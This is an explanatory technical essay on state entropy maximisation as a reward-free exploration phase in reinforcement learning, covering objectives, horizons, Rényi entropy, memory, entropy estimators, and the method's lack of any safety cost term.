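# State Entropy Maximisation as a Separate Exploration Phase in Reinforcement Learning, and Its Neglect of Safety

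## Exploring first and learning the task later

State entropy maximisation is a reinforcement learning method for exploring an environment before anyone has set a task. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Normally the reward is in place when training starts. In state entropy maximisation, the agent first trains without a task reward, learning to spread its time as evenly as it can over the situations in the environment. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how even that spread is. The agent is later given a task, or several in succession, and starts on them with whatever the first period produced.

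### The vocabulary, in one building

As an example, a wheeled robot moves around a building with four rooms: a charging room where it always starts, an office, a store room, and a room with an open stairwell. A *state* is one configuration of the environment, in this case the robot's position on the floor plan. An *action* is a choice open to the agent, here the robot, such as driving one metre north. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next. It can be random, since wheels slip, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each action in every state. An *episode* is one run from the charging room until someone resets the robot, and its *horizon* is the number of steps.

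*Reward* is the number the agent receives after a step. Suppose the task is to find a parcel in the store room. The reward could then be 1 on reaching the parcel and 0 on every other step. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. Many papers discount later rewards, as Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do in their survey:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

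The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. States, actions, transitions and rewards make up a Markov decision process. Without the rewards, it is a controlled Markov process, which is the setting for all the exploration described here.

### Why random action fails

The parcel reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero at almost every step. A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing returns. Until the robot has found the parcel once, every return is zero and the algorithm has no differences to learn from, so the robot has to find the parcel by luck the first time.

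The amount of luck needed depends on how many correct actions the route requires in a row. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calculates this for an N by N grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it falls. A chest in the bottom right corner opens only after N consecutive moves to the right. An agent that picks each move by coin toss succeeds with probability (1/2)^N per episode, so it needs 2^N episodes on average. For N = 50 that is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. (The paper gives "over a quintillion", which is nearly a thousand times too high, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) On the same grid, an agent that moves right whenever it knows which action does so, and otherwise tries an action at random, opens the chest within 50 episodes.

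Most practical systems act at random only some of the time. A common rule, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally takes a random one, but it has the same weakness as acting wholly at random. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) examines a grid world with a horizon of 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. With reward only at the goal, the number of samples the rule needs grows like the number of actions raised to the power of the horizon. The same rule works well when there are small extra rewards along the route, but whoever places them must already know the task and roughly how to do it.

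### Two answers

One answer is to pay the agent for novelty while it learns the task. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes the usual form:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward.

An *intrinsic reward* is one that the algorithm computes from the agent's own experience, and β sets its weight. A classic choice is one divided by the square root of the number of visits to the state so far. The robot earns a reward of 1 for its first visit to a corner of the office and 0.1 for its hundredth. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes training on such a combined reward as the dominant approach to hard exploration.

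Adding an exploration bonus to the task reward has known drawbacks. The policy that maximises the sum of the two may not be the best one for the task. For that reason, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls for bonuses that fade to zero once the agent has learned how its surroundings behave. Some bonuses never fade. An agent rewarded for failed predictions, for example, can keep earning the bonus by watching a television that shows random noise. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this distraction alongside the bias towards suboptimal policies. Mhammedi and Cohan add that the reward keeps changing as the agent sees more, so the policy has to keep adapting to it.

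Mhammedi and Cohan's results suggest that training a policy with exploration bonuses can be much less effective than searching first and training afterwards. On the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a standard test of exploration with sparse rewards, three bonus-based methods score between about 8,000 and 14,500 points. Mhammedi and Cohan search for good trajectories without training a policy, then train one on those trajectories, and average 196,312 points. This only partly supports exploring without a task, because their search still ranks candidates by game score and uses novelty to break ties. It also restores saved simulator states at will, which they concede is often impractical on physical systems.

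The other approach removes the task reward from exploration. *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning via State Entropy Maximization* (Mutti, 2022) divides learning into two phases. In the *exploration phase*, the agent interacts with the environment without a task reward. In the *task phase*, it receives a reward function for the same environment and learns to maximise that reward using what the first phase produced. The agent still has an intrinsic reward while exploring, but no task reward competes with it. Mhammedi and Cohan trace the theory behind this separation to an explicit explore-or-exploit algorithm from 2002 and a 2020 result showing that pure exploration can be enough for efficient planning later, at least when there are few enough states to list.

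Exploring first lets an agent reuse what it learns across tasks. A robot that has learned to get around a whole building can look for a parcel this week and check the windows next week without exploring again. Mutti states the assumption behind this approach, which is that the agent can interact freely with its environment in the exploration phase but must do so sparingly in the task phase. That is reasonable in a simulator, but less obviously so for a physical robot that could fall down a stairwell.

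### Measuring the spread of visits

To train for even coverage, the algorithm needs a number that rises as coverage becomes more even. This number is computed from the *state distribution*, the share of time an agent following a given policy spends in each state. With a horizon of T steps, the share for state s is the probability that the agent is in s at a given step, averaged over all T steps. Papers that use discounting give earlier steps more weight. The state distribution is also called the occupancy or the visitation distribution.

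*Shannon entropy* turns such a distribution into one number. For shares d(s),

H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log₂ d(s),

where a state with zero share contributes zero. Applied to the state distribution, this is the *state entropy*. Treat each of the robot's four rooms as one state and compare two policies:

| Room | Even share | Contribution (bits) | Uneven share | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging room | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
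| Office | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Store room | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Stairwell room | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| State entropy | | 2.00 | | 1.36 |

The maximum state entropy is two bits for four states and log₂ n bits for n states. A robot that never leaves the charging room has a state entropy of zero. Many papers use natural logarithms, which rescales the values but doesn't change their ranking.

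*SEMDICE* (2025) gives a worst-case argument for aiming at an even state distribution. If the least favourable reward function arrives later, and the agent is penalised for moving away from the state distribution it has learned, then starting from the even distribution gives the smallest regret, meaning the smallest shortfall from the best policy for that reward. The argument is sound for an operator who knows nothing about the coming task, but it is less useful to one who knows that every job will be in the office.

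An agent that visits states evenly may also not learn the most about its environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a three-state environment in which one possible first action would reveal an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises state entropy in this environment skips that action, goes to a random state that reveals nothing, and stays there.

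### State entropy is not policy entropy

Reinforcement learning already used the word "entropy" for *policy entropy*, the randomness of the agent's choice of action in a state. Its formula is the same as for state entropy, but with action probabilities in place of the shares of time spent in each state. Many standard algorithms add policy entropy to the reward so that the policy does not settle on one action too early. High policy entropy does not guarantee high state entropy, and in a corridor the two can differ greatly.

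A robot starts at one end of a corridor of 100 cells and can move forward or back. A policy that chooses between the two with equal probability at every step has the maximum policy entropy, one bit in every cell. But its steps mostly cancel out, so after 100 steps the robot is on average about eight cells from where it began, and reaching the far end takes close to 10,000 steps. A policy that always moves forward has zero policy entropy, but over a horizon of 100 it occupies every cell exactly once, which gives the maximum state entropy of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

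Islam, Ahmed and Precup (2019), in *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization*, saw the same thing in trained agents. One of their grid worlds has three rooms joined by small doors, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The agent trained with policy entropy alone wandered, barely left the first room and never entered the third. Adding a state entropy term enabled the agent to reach the goal. The paper approximated this term from a learned encoding of the states and showed coverage only through maps of where the agents went, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

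Random action sometimes explores well. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) measured the share of cells in a small U-shaped maze that a policy visited over 50 trajectories. The random policy visited 76 per cent. When the agents worked from images, five of the six trained exploration methods did worse, and only their own method did better, at 81 per cent. Visiting each cell once is a weaker test than spending equal time in each, but the result is still a good reason to compare an exploration phase with a random policy first, since training may add little coverage in a small space with no bottlenecks.

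State entropy is also useful outside the exploration phase, when added to a task reward. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a manipulation task and then placed an obstacle on the best path. The agent trained with policy entropy had varied its behaviour only around that path, and it failed when the path was blocked. The agent trained with state entropy had spread its behaviour over several good paths and often got round the obstacle.

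### The loop and what it leaves behind

An exploration phase repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Estimate from the record how the visits spread over the states.
3. Give each state an intrinsic reward that is higher the rarer the state is, and update the policy to earn more of it.
4. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

A natural intrinsic reward is −log₂ d(s). Under the uneven policy in the table, the robot receives a reward of 0.51 for each visit to the charging room and 3.32 for each visit to any other room. Averaged over the robot's time, the reward is 1.36, which is the state entropy.

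The rewards are valid only for the policy that generated them. If the robot fully optimises for the current rewards, it abandons the charging room. That room then becomes the rarely visited state, so the next round of rewards leads the robot back. Pratticò and colleagues observed this kind of swing in several established methods. Over the whole of training the agents went nearly everywhere, but the policy at any one moment often kept to a single region. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the state entropy objective, avoids the problem by keeping a weighted mixture of all the policies found so far.

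The swing matters because the exploration phase can pass on different things for learning the task. It can pass on the final policy as a starting point, or the *data set* of recorded transitions, from which an algorithm can learn without further interaction. It can also pass on a *representation*, a learned compression of raw observations such as camera images into a few useful numbers. Some methods pass on a model of the transitions as well. An agent that swung from room to room leaves a good data set but a poor policy. However, the data set helps directly only if someone can work out afterwards what reward each recorded step would have earned. Pratticò and colleagues argue that the policy is what matters when the robot discovers the reward only by arriving at the parcel.

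### No term for harm

The exploration loop does not distinguish the stairwell from the office, because Hazan and colleagues define their objectives solely through how often the agent visits each state, not what happens to it there. To reach the maximum entropy of two bits in the four-room building, the robot must spend a quarter of its time in the room with the stairwell. The intrinsic reward adds to the danger because it is highest for the states the robot has visited least, including any hazardous ones it has so far missed by luck. A task reward might have discouraged falls, since a broken robot cannot deliver parcels, but the exploration phase has no task reward. Exploring first is justified by the assumption that interaction takes few resources, so that assumption has to hold even after counting the damage from every accident.

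Researchers commonly express the missing information with a *cost signal*, a number separate from reward that is usually 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. A *cost budget* is the largest expected total cost per episode that a safe policy may have. A budget of 0.1, for example, would allow the robot at most one unsafe step every ten episodes on average.

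## Choosing which distribution to spread out

Before training, whoever runs an exploration phase has to choose which steps to count, what to record at each step, and how to measure evenness. Papers use "state entropy" for several combinations of these choices, and two such combinations can rank the same pair of policies in opposite order.

### Which steps count

Let dₜ(s) be the probability that an agent following a given policy is in state s at step t. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) gives three ways of turning these probabilities into one state distribution. The last column of the table applies each to the forward-driving robot in the 100-cell corridor, except that the robot now stays against the wall once it reaches the end.

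| State distribution | Formula | Entropy in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon | (1/T) Σ dₜ(s), for t from 0 to T − 1 | 6.6 bits (T = 100) |
| Discounted | (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ dₜ(s), for t from 0 to infinity | 5.1 bits (γ = 0.99) |
| Long-run | the limit of dₜ(s) as t grows | 0 bits |

With discounting, the last cell gets 37 per cent of the weight, because the robot stays there for all the remaining steps. In the long run, the last cell gets all the weight. The same policy is therefore the best possible under one formula and the worst possible under another.

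The finite-horizon formula suits a robot that someone resets after every run, and the long-run formula suits one that works for months without a reset. Hazan and colleagues use discounting, which acts as a soft horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the weight.

The long-run formula is most useful when the agent can return from anywhere it goes, since otherwise it measures only where the agent ends up. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, maximise the finite-horizon version with an algorithm called MEPOL, but they also assume that the agent can always return, whatever its policy. They note that this assumption excludes dangerous states. It fails, for example, if a robot can fall down a stairwell and be unable to climb back up.

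All three formulas average the visits and then take the entropy. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the entropy at each step and adds up the results. The forward-driving robot then scores zero, because its position at each step is certain. Tiapkin and colleagues prefer this sum when the transition probabilities change from step to step, since the agent then needs experience of every state at every step. If the probabilities stay the same, a visit at step 5 is as informative as one at step 50, so the average is enough.

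Tiapkin and colleagues also study *trajectory entropy*, the entropy of the whole sequence of states and actions. When transitions are deterministic, the policy that maximises it chooses every action with equal probability, as the robot that wandered eight cells in 100 steps did. "Maximum entropy exploration" can refer to different entropies, so it is worth checking which one a paper maximises.

### What the horizon does

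The horizon T in the finite-horizon formula is a setting of the exploration phase, and a poor choice can lead to a poor policy. Mutti and colleagues tested MEPOL on a map of four rooms joined by four hallways. Each room is 5 units wide and the agent moves at most 0.2 units along each axis per step, so it needs at least 25 steps to cross one room. They trained policies with different horizons, ran each policy for numbers of steps other than its training horizon, and measured the entropy it reached.

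Policies trained over shorter horizons spread out sooner, but others reached a higher peak entropy. When the policy trained over 200 steps ran for longer, the entropy of its position fell as the run went on, and its average entropy over the whole run was also poor. Two hundred steps are too few to cover four rooms evenly, so training had fitted the policy to the places that were easy to reach. The later task experiments on the same map used policies trained over 1,200 steps.

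In the same test on a simulated humanoid, by contrast, the policies kept spreading out beyond their training horizon. Mutti and colleagues attribute this to the open ground, which had no obstacles to make short-range behaviour worthwhile. The explanation is plausible, though two environments are little evidence, and it suggests that a short horizon does the most harm in buildings with walls and doorways.

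They advise matching the training horizon to the horizon of the coming task. This requires some knowledge of the task, which is assumed to be unknown. An operator may still know how long a battery lasts or how often someone will reset the robot, and can use either figure as a starting point.

### States, actions and chosen variables

A state distribution records where the agent has been but not what it did there. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, illustrate the problem with an example that has five states and two actions. One action moves the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to the first. The policy they give as maximising state entropy is deterministic, so it tries one action per state and leaves five of the ten state-action pairs untried. If a later task rewards going back from the second state,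 the data may contain no example of that step, in which case planning from the data will not find it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore spread visits over *state-action pairs*. The distribution d(s, a) is the share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. With their objective, a data set needs 44 samples on average to include all ten pairs. Perfectly even sampling would need 29, but it is impossible in this environment because the agent can reach the later states only by a run of forward moves.

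The entropies of the two distributions differ by a familiar term:

H(d(s, a)) = H(d(s)) + Σₛ d(s) H(π(·|s)).

The sum on the right is the policy entropy, averaged over the states the agent visits. An agent that maximises the entropy of state-action pairs may therefore accept less even coverage of states in return for more varied actions. This trade-off makes sense if the exploration phase is meant to produce a data set for planning, which requires the outcome of every action, but less sense if the goal is a policy that gets around the building.

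The operator must also choose which state variables to include in the entropy. In the MEPOL experiments, the policy received every variable, but Mutti and colleagues computed the entropy over only some of them: 7 of 29 for a simulated four-legged "ant" (the position and orientation of its torso), 24 of 47 for the humanoid, and 24 of 63 for a robotic hand. They left out velocities because the readings were unstable and spiky, and because spreading out one group of variables can reduce the spread of another. The algorithm could have handled more variables, since it also raised the entropy in a version of the grid with 200.

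For two later tasks, moving the ant far from its starting point and getting the humanoid to stand up, the exploration phase counted only spatial coordinates. Policies trained on longer lists of variables also learned these tasks, but more slowly. A good choice of variables therefore brings information about the task into a phase that is meant to do without it. The choice also determines what the agent will seek out. If battery charge is on the list, an even distribution requires the robot to spend as much time with its battery nearly flat as with it fully charged.

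### Shannon or Rényi entropy

Shannon entropy is one member of a family. The *Rényi entropy* of a distribution d, with a parameter α that is positive and not equal to 1, is

H_α(d) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σₓ d(x)^α.

As α approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. As α approaches 0, it becomes the logarithm of the number of outcomes with nonzero probability. Smaller values of α give more weight to rare outcomes.

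Zhang and colleagues prefer small α because of what a planner needs. In a deterministic environment, a data set that contains every state-action pair at least once describes the environment completely. The best exploring policy is then the one that collects every pair in the fewest samples, which is the coupon collector's problem from probability theory. The expected number of samples shoots up when any pair becomes very rare, but Shannon entropy can stay high. The four-room building shows the effect, if each sample is an independent draw of a room:

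| Shares of the four rooms | Shannon entropy (bits) | Rényi entropy, α = 0.5 (bits) | Expected draws to see every room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.3 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0.001 | 1.59 | 1.64 | 1,000 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 18.3 |

Shannon entropy is higher for the second row than for the third, although the second takes over fifty times as many draws to see every room. Rényi entropy with α = 0.5 is higher for the third. If the nearly unvisited room has the stairwell, the Rényi objective also pushes the robot towards it harder than the Shannon objective does.

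Zhang and colleagues add a guarantee for random environments. They use a separate maximising policy for each step of the episode and collect trajectories from all of them. The number of trajectories sufficient for near-optimal planning under any reward then grows roughly as

(T²SA/ε)^k, with k = 2 + α/(1 − α),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε sets the permitted shortfall. The exponent is 3 for α = 0.5 and 11 for α = 0.9, and it becomes infinite as α approaches 1. That is weaker evidence against Shannon entropy than it looks, because the formula gives a sufficient number of trajectories and not a necessary one. Nor can α be exactly zero, since a room with a share of one in a million would then count as much as any other.

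### When memory matters

A *memoryless* policy chooses its action from the current state alone, or from the state and the step number. For the three distributions in the first table, such a policy can match the entropy of any policy that uses its full history. Mutti and colleagues show this by constructing the memoryless policy from the history-based one. In each state at each step, it picks actions with the same frequencies as the original policy, averaged over all the histories that lead there. It therefore has the same dₜ at every step, and so the same entropy.

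But dₜ describes an average over infinitely many episodes, and a single episode can look quite different. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to walk round both. The best policy that looks only at the agent's position tosses a coin each time the agent stands in the middle. Across many episodes the two rooms get equal time, yet in half of the episodes the agent walks round the same room twice. (The paper calls "left twice", "right twice" and "one of each" equally likely, but with a fair coin the mixed outcome has a probability of one half.)

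Computing the entropy of the visits within each episode, then averaging over episodes, captures the difference. Counting only the two rooms, the coin-tossing policy has an average per-episode entropy of 0.5 bits, although the entropy of its average visit distribution is 1 bit. An agent that remembers the first room and then takes the other scores 1 bit on both measures. A step counter would also work here, because the agent always returns to the middle at the same step. If the agent's wheels slip, it can no longer tell from the step count which room it has visited, so it has to remember.

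Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for the single-episode measure, and that memoryless policies do strictly worse whenever the best of them has to randomise. They illustrate this on two three-state problems, over 9 and 10 steps. In the simplified two-room problem, the policy with memory produced the best possible episode every time, while the memoryless one often did not.

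Memory makes the optimal policy harder to compute, because the number of possible state sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Three states over nine steps already allow up to 19,683. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient method works in all cases. In his thesis, Mutti concludes that maximising state entropy over a limited number of trials is inherently harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Limiting memory to the last few states, or to a tally of visits in which older ones count for less, reduces the computation. Remembering two states is enough in the simplified two-room problem, but in the other test problem, a chain with one end that is hard to reach, any memory shorter than the whole episode gives worse results.

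Whether memory is worth adding depends on how the operator will use the result. For a data set from thousands of episodes, coverage only needs to be even on average. Hazan and colleagues' mixtures of policies work this way. The agent picks one policy at the start of each episode, so visits even out only across episodes. Memory matters more for a physical robot that gets a single run, because it has no later episodes in which to visit a room it missed.

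### The case for even coverage

The usual argument for spreading visits evenly is that nobody knows the tasks during the exploration phase, any state may turn out to be the goal, and an even distribution minimises the worst-case regret. The SEMDICE argument reaches the same conclusion for an agent that is penalised for leaving its learned distribution. In the MEPOL paper, Mutti and colleagues rely instead on a lemma from *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018), a study of which practice tasks best prepare an agent to learn new ones quickly.

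The lemma concerns a simple kind of search in a deterministic environment. The agent earns a reward only if it is in the goal state at the last step of the episode. It repeats one exploring policy, episode after episode, until it hits the goal, and from then on it goes straight there. If the policy ends an episode in state s with probability ρ(s), the agent needs 1/ρ(s) episodes on average to find a goal at s. If the goal is at s with probability p(s), then

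expected regret = Σₛ p(s)/ρ(s).

If ρ is uniform over n states, finding the goal takes n episodes on average, wherever the goal is. Any non-uniform ρ gives some state a probability below 1/n, and a goal in that state takes more than n episodes on average to find. A uniform ρ therefore minimises the average number of episodes needed to find the worst-case goal.

The proof is sound, but operators often know something about p. Gupta and colleagues show that the best ρ is then proportional to the square root of p. Suppose the goal is in the office with probability 0.64, in the charging room or the store room with probability 0.16 each, and in the stairwell room with probability 0.04. The best ρ gives these rooms shares of 44, 22, 22 and 11 per cent, and the search takes 3.24 episodes on average. It takes 4 if the shares are even or if they match the goal probabilities.

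The assumption that any state may be the goal is also false. Nobody will ask the robot to finish at the bottom of the stairs, and the square-root rule gives a state with p = 0 a share of zero. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a goal while avoiding a dangerous region is not a simple goal-reaching task. To include such cases, they consider tasks that reward one exact trajectory. The best worst-case policy then spreads probability evenly over trajectories instead of states. In a deterministic environment with the same actions available everywhere, this policy chooses every action at random, as does the coin-tossing agent that almost never reaches the chest. They concede that the extension is loose, because it covers many tasks that no ordinary reward would produce.

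The distribution ρ in the lemma also differs from the one MEPOL spreads out, because ρ describes the agent's position at the last step, whereas MEPOL averages over all steps. The forward-driving robot's average distribution over 100 steps is perfectly even, but the robot always finishes in the last cell. Its search therefore never succeeds if the task is to finish in cell 30, but succeeds in the first episode if passing through that cell is enough. The average distribution is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether the search will succeed.

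Two further conditions limit the lemma. First, the search keeps no record of failed attempts, so the robot may try the same empty room repeatedly. Trying four rooms in random order without repeats would find the goal in 2.5 episodes on average instead of 4. Second, the environment may not permit an even distribution. The worst case then depends only on the smallest share, and Shannon entropy can be a poor measure of that share. In the table of room shares, the distribution whose rarest room takes 1,000 episodes to find has higher entropy than the one whose rarest room takes 10. The argument therefore supports giving every plausible goal a reasonable share, which is a weaker recommendation than maximising entropy over all states.

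### A three-state counterexample

A short calculation shows why an agent that maximises state entropy skips the informative action in the three-state environment that Viteri and colleagues published in October 2026. The environment is like a building in which the agent starts in a hall with a door and a lift. The door always leads to the same one of two rooms, but the agent does not know which. The lift is equally likely to stop at either room. Neither room has an exit. The agent can learn where the door leads by going through it, which the paper calls the test action, but not by taking the lift, the random action.

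Let p be the probability that the agent chooses the door. Under the discounted formula, the shares are

- hall: 1 − γ
- room behind the door: γ(1 + p)/2
- other room: γ(1 − p)/2

and the state entropy is

h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2),

where h(u) is the entropy of a two-way split into u and 1 − u. The first term does not depend on the agent's choice. The second is largest when the two rooms get equal shares, which happens only at p = 0. With γ = 0.9, always taking the lift gives 1.37 bits and always taking the door gives 0.47.

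Every policy that maximises state entropy therefore takes the lift with certainty, for any γ between 0 and 1. The agent's history then looks the same wherever the door leads, so its guess about the door is right half the time. An agent that goes through the door learns where it leads after one step. This resembles the noisy television problem, because the lift's randomness spreads the agent across states and the agent learns nothing from it.

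Measuring entropy over state-action pairs weakens the result but does not eliminate it. Trying both actions in the hall now adds to the entropy, so with γ = 0.9 the best policy takes the door about 17 per cent of the time, but this share falls towards zero as γ approaches 1.

The counterexample applies to a policy judged on a single run. Viteri and colleagues state that training with repeated resets, as in Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, is a different setting. An agent that returns to the hall thousands of times during training will probably try the door at some point, and the recorded data will show where it leads. But if training maximises state entropy, the final policy still takes the lift, and an operator who keeps only that policy and discards the data loses the record of where the door leads.

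## Estimating the entropy of visited states

The formulas so far treat the state distribution as known, but in practice the algorithm has only a list of visited states and must estimate the entropy from it. Training maximises this estimate, so the agent may learn behaviour that inflates it without spreading out the visits. This section uses natural logarithms, so entropies are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

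### Counting visits in bins

The simplest estimator divides the range of each state variable into intervals, which splits the state space into *bins*, and applies the Shannon formula to the share of visits in each bin. If the states are already few and discrete, as in a grid world, each state is its own bin and the only error comes from the limited number of visits.

Hazan and colleagues divided the states into bins in all their experiments. For a car in a valley and a pendulum, which have two state variables each, grids of 10 × 9 and 8 × 8 were enough. But p variables with b bins each make b^p bins, so the simulated ant's 29 variables would give about 10³⁴ at 15 bins each. They therefore kept the ant's horizontal position and compressed the other 27 variables into five random combinations, which still left 16 × 16 × 15⁵ bins, or about 194 million. They estimated the distribution from 100,000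 steps, which can reach at most about one bin in 1,900.

With so few visits per bin, the number of visits limits the entropy estimate. The binned entropy of N visits is at most ln N, which it reaches when every visit falls in a different bin. For 100,000 visits this maximum is 11.5 nats, whereas an even distribution over all the ant's bins would have an entropy of 19.1 nats. Any policy that rarely returns to the same bin therefore scores close to 11.5, however widely its visits are spread.

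Wider bins collect more visits each but hide movement within them. The ant's position bins were 1.5 units wide, so moving around inside one counts the same as standing still. In *SUN*, a paper on choosing goals for exploration, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) found no workable bin width for a simulated moon lander with six continuous variables. At 50 bins per variable, nearly every visited state had its own bin, so the entropy only tracked the number of occupied bins. They also constructed two samples that fill the same nine bins equally, one packed tightly within each bin and the other loosely. Both have a binned entropy of ln 9, or 2.20 nats. Nearest-neighbour estimates of their entropy differ by 3.2 nats, equivalent to a 25-fold difference in volume.

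Bins also need outer limits, but the lander's height has none, so Yang and colleagues had to choose a cut-off. Some bins may be unreachable. For example, the car in the valley cannot have every combination of position and speed, so even a perfect explorer cannot reach the theoretical maximum entropy.

When the estimate is used to compute the reward −ln d(s), the reward is infinite for any state whose bin is empty. To avoid this, Hazan and colleagues add a small constant σ to d(s) inside the logarithm. For n states, this changes the entropy by at most nσ, which is under 0.01 nats for the car's 90 bins if σ is 0.0001.

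### Fitting a density model

A density model replaces the bins with a smooth function f(s) that is high where visits are concentrated. The entropy estimate is the average of −ln f(s) over the visited states. The simplest version, kernel density estimation, places a small bump on each visited state and adds the bumps together. Bump width matters just as bin width does, since narrow bumps give every sample its own spike and wide ones blur neighbouring rooms together. The density model can also be a neural network.

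The quantity estimated is now *differential entropy*, −∫ f(s) ln f(s) ds, whose zero point depends on the units used to measure the state. A uniform distribution over an interval of length L has differential entropy ln L, which is negative if L is below 1. A negative score therefore does not indicate a fault, and a score means little without another to compare it with.

Delattre and Fournier (2016) point out in *On the Kozachenko-Leonenko entropy estimator* that kernel methods require some knowledge of the density's tails, where states are rarely visited. Because −ln f(s) is largest there, a badly fitted tail distorts the entropy estimate, and it distorts the intrinsic reward most for the rarest states.

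Density models can also need a lot of data. When Mutti and colleagues ran Hazan and colleagues' method on the simulated humanoid with a kernel density model, they used 20 runs of 50,000 steps for each density estimate, because shorter runs gave unreliable densities. MEPOL, which uses nearest-neighbour distances, needed 20 runs of 500 steps. Part of this hundredfold difference arose because the density model had to describe a mixture of up to 30 policies and MEPOL only one.

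Yang and colleagues estimate density with less computation by counting the stored states within a fixed radius of each state. They tuned only the radius. A nearest-neighbour estimator instead fixes the number of neighbours and measures the radius that contains them, so the radius is automatically smaller in crowded regions and larger in sparse ones.

### Nearest-neighbour distances

*K-Myriad* (2026), which trains several exploring agents in parallel, describes the k-nearest-neighbour estimate as a common approach for continuous states with many variables. The version in Mutti and colleagues' MEPOL paper is

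Ĥₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ln(N Vᵢ / k) + ln k − Ψ(k),

with Vᵢ = π^(p/2) Rᵢ^p / Γ(p/2 + 1).

- N is the number of visited states in the sample.
- k is the number of neighbours, which the operator chooses.
- p is the number of state variables that count towards the entropy.
- Rᵢ is the distance from state i to its k-th nearest neighbour in the sample.
- Vᵢ is the volume of a p-dimensional ball with radius Rᵢ. It equals 2Rᵢ for one variable and πRᵢ² for two.
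- Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.
- Ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ.

The ball around state i has volume Vᵢ and contains about k of the N sampled states, so the density there is roughly k/(N Vᵢ). The negative logarithm of this density is ln(N Vᵢ/k), and its average over the sample estimates the entropy. The estimate treats the density as constant inside each ball.

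The last two terms, ln k − Ψ(k), correct a bias from using only a few neighbours. They add 0.577 for k = 1, 0.130 for k = 4 and 0.010 for k = 50. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses the same estimator, notes that without the correction the estimate is reliable only when both k and N are large.

As an example, suppose that two robots each record four positions in a corridor, and take k = 1:

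| Positions (metres) | Rᵢ | Vᵢ | ln(N Vᵢ/k) | Correction | Estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.079 | 0.577 | 2.66 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.223 | 0.577 | 0.35 |

The first robot's positions are ten times as far apart, and its score is higher by 2.30, which is ln 10.

Only this comparison is meaningful, because the sample is so small and regular. An even spread over four metres has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, so the estimate of 2.66 is far too high. The correction is designed for randomly scattered points, many of which have a very close neighbour, and evenly spaced points never do. Published variants of the formula also give different estimates for so few points. *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances* (Berrett, Samworth and Yuan, 2016) uses N − 1 in place of N, which gives 2.37 for the first robot. Yang and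 colleagues use Ψ(N) in place of ln N, which gives 2.53. The variants converge as N grows, and all of them give a gap of ln 10 between the two robots.

Recording the first robot's positions in units of ten metres would also produce the second row, lowering the score by ln 10 even though the robot behaved the same way. In general, multiplying one state variable by c adds ln c to the differential entropy of every policy, so scores are comparable only if they use the same units.

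### More variables, less accuracy

Nearest-neighbour estimates avoid the explosion in the number of bins, but they also get worse as the number of variables grows. Berrett and colleagues show that for up to three variables, and a smooth enough density, the estimate is asymptotically as accurate as one computed from the true density. From four variables on, a systematic error usually dominates. For p variables, its leading part is proportional to (k/N)^(2/p), so halving it takes 2^(p/2) times as many samples. This is twice as many for 2 variables, about 11 times as many for the 7 in MEPOL's entropy estimate for the ant, and 4,096 times as many for the 24 in its estimate for the humanoid.

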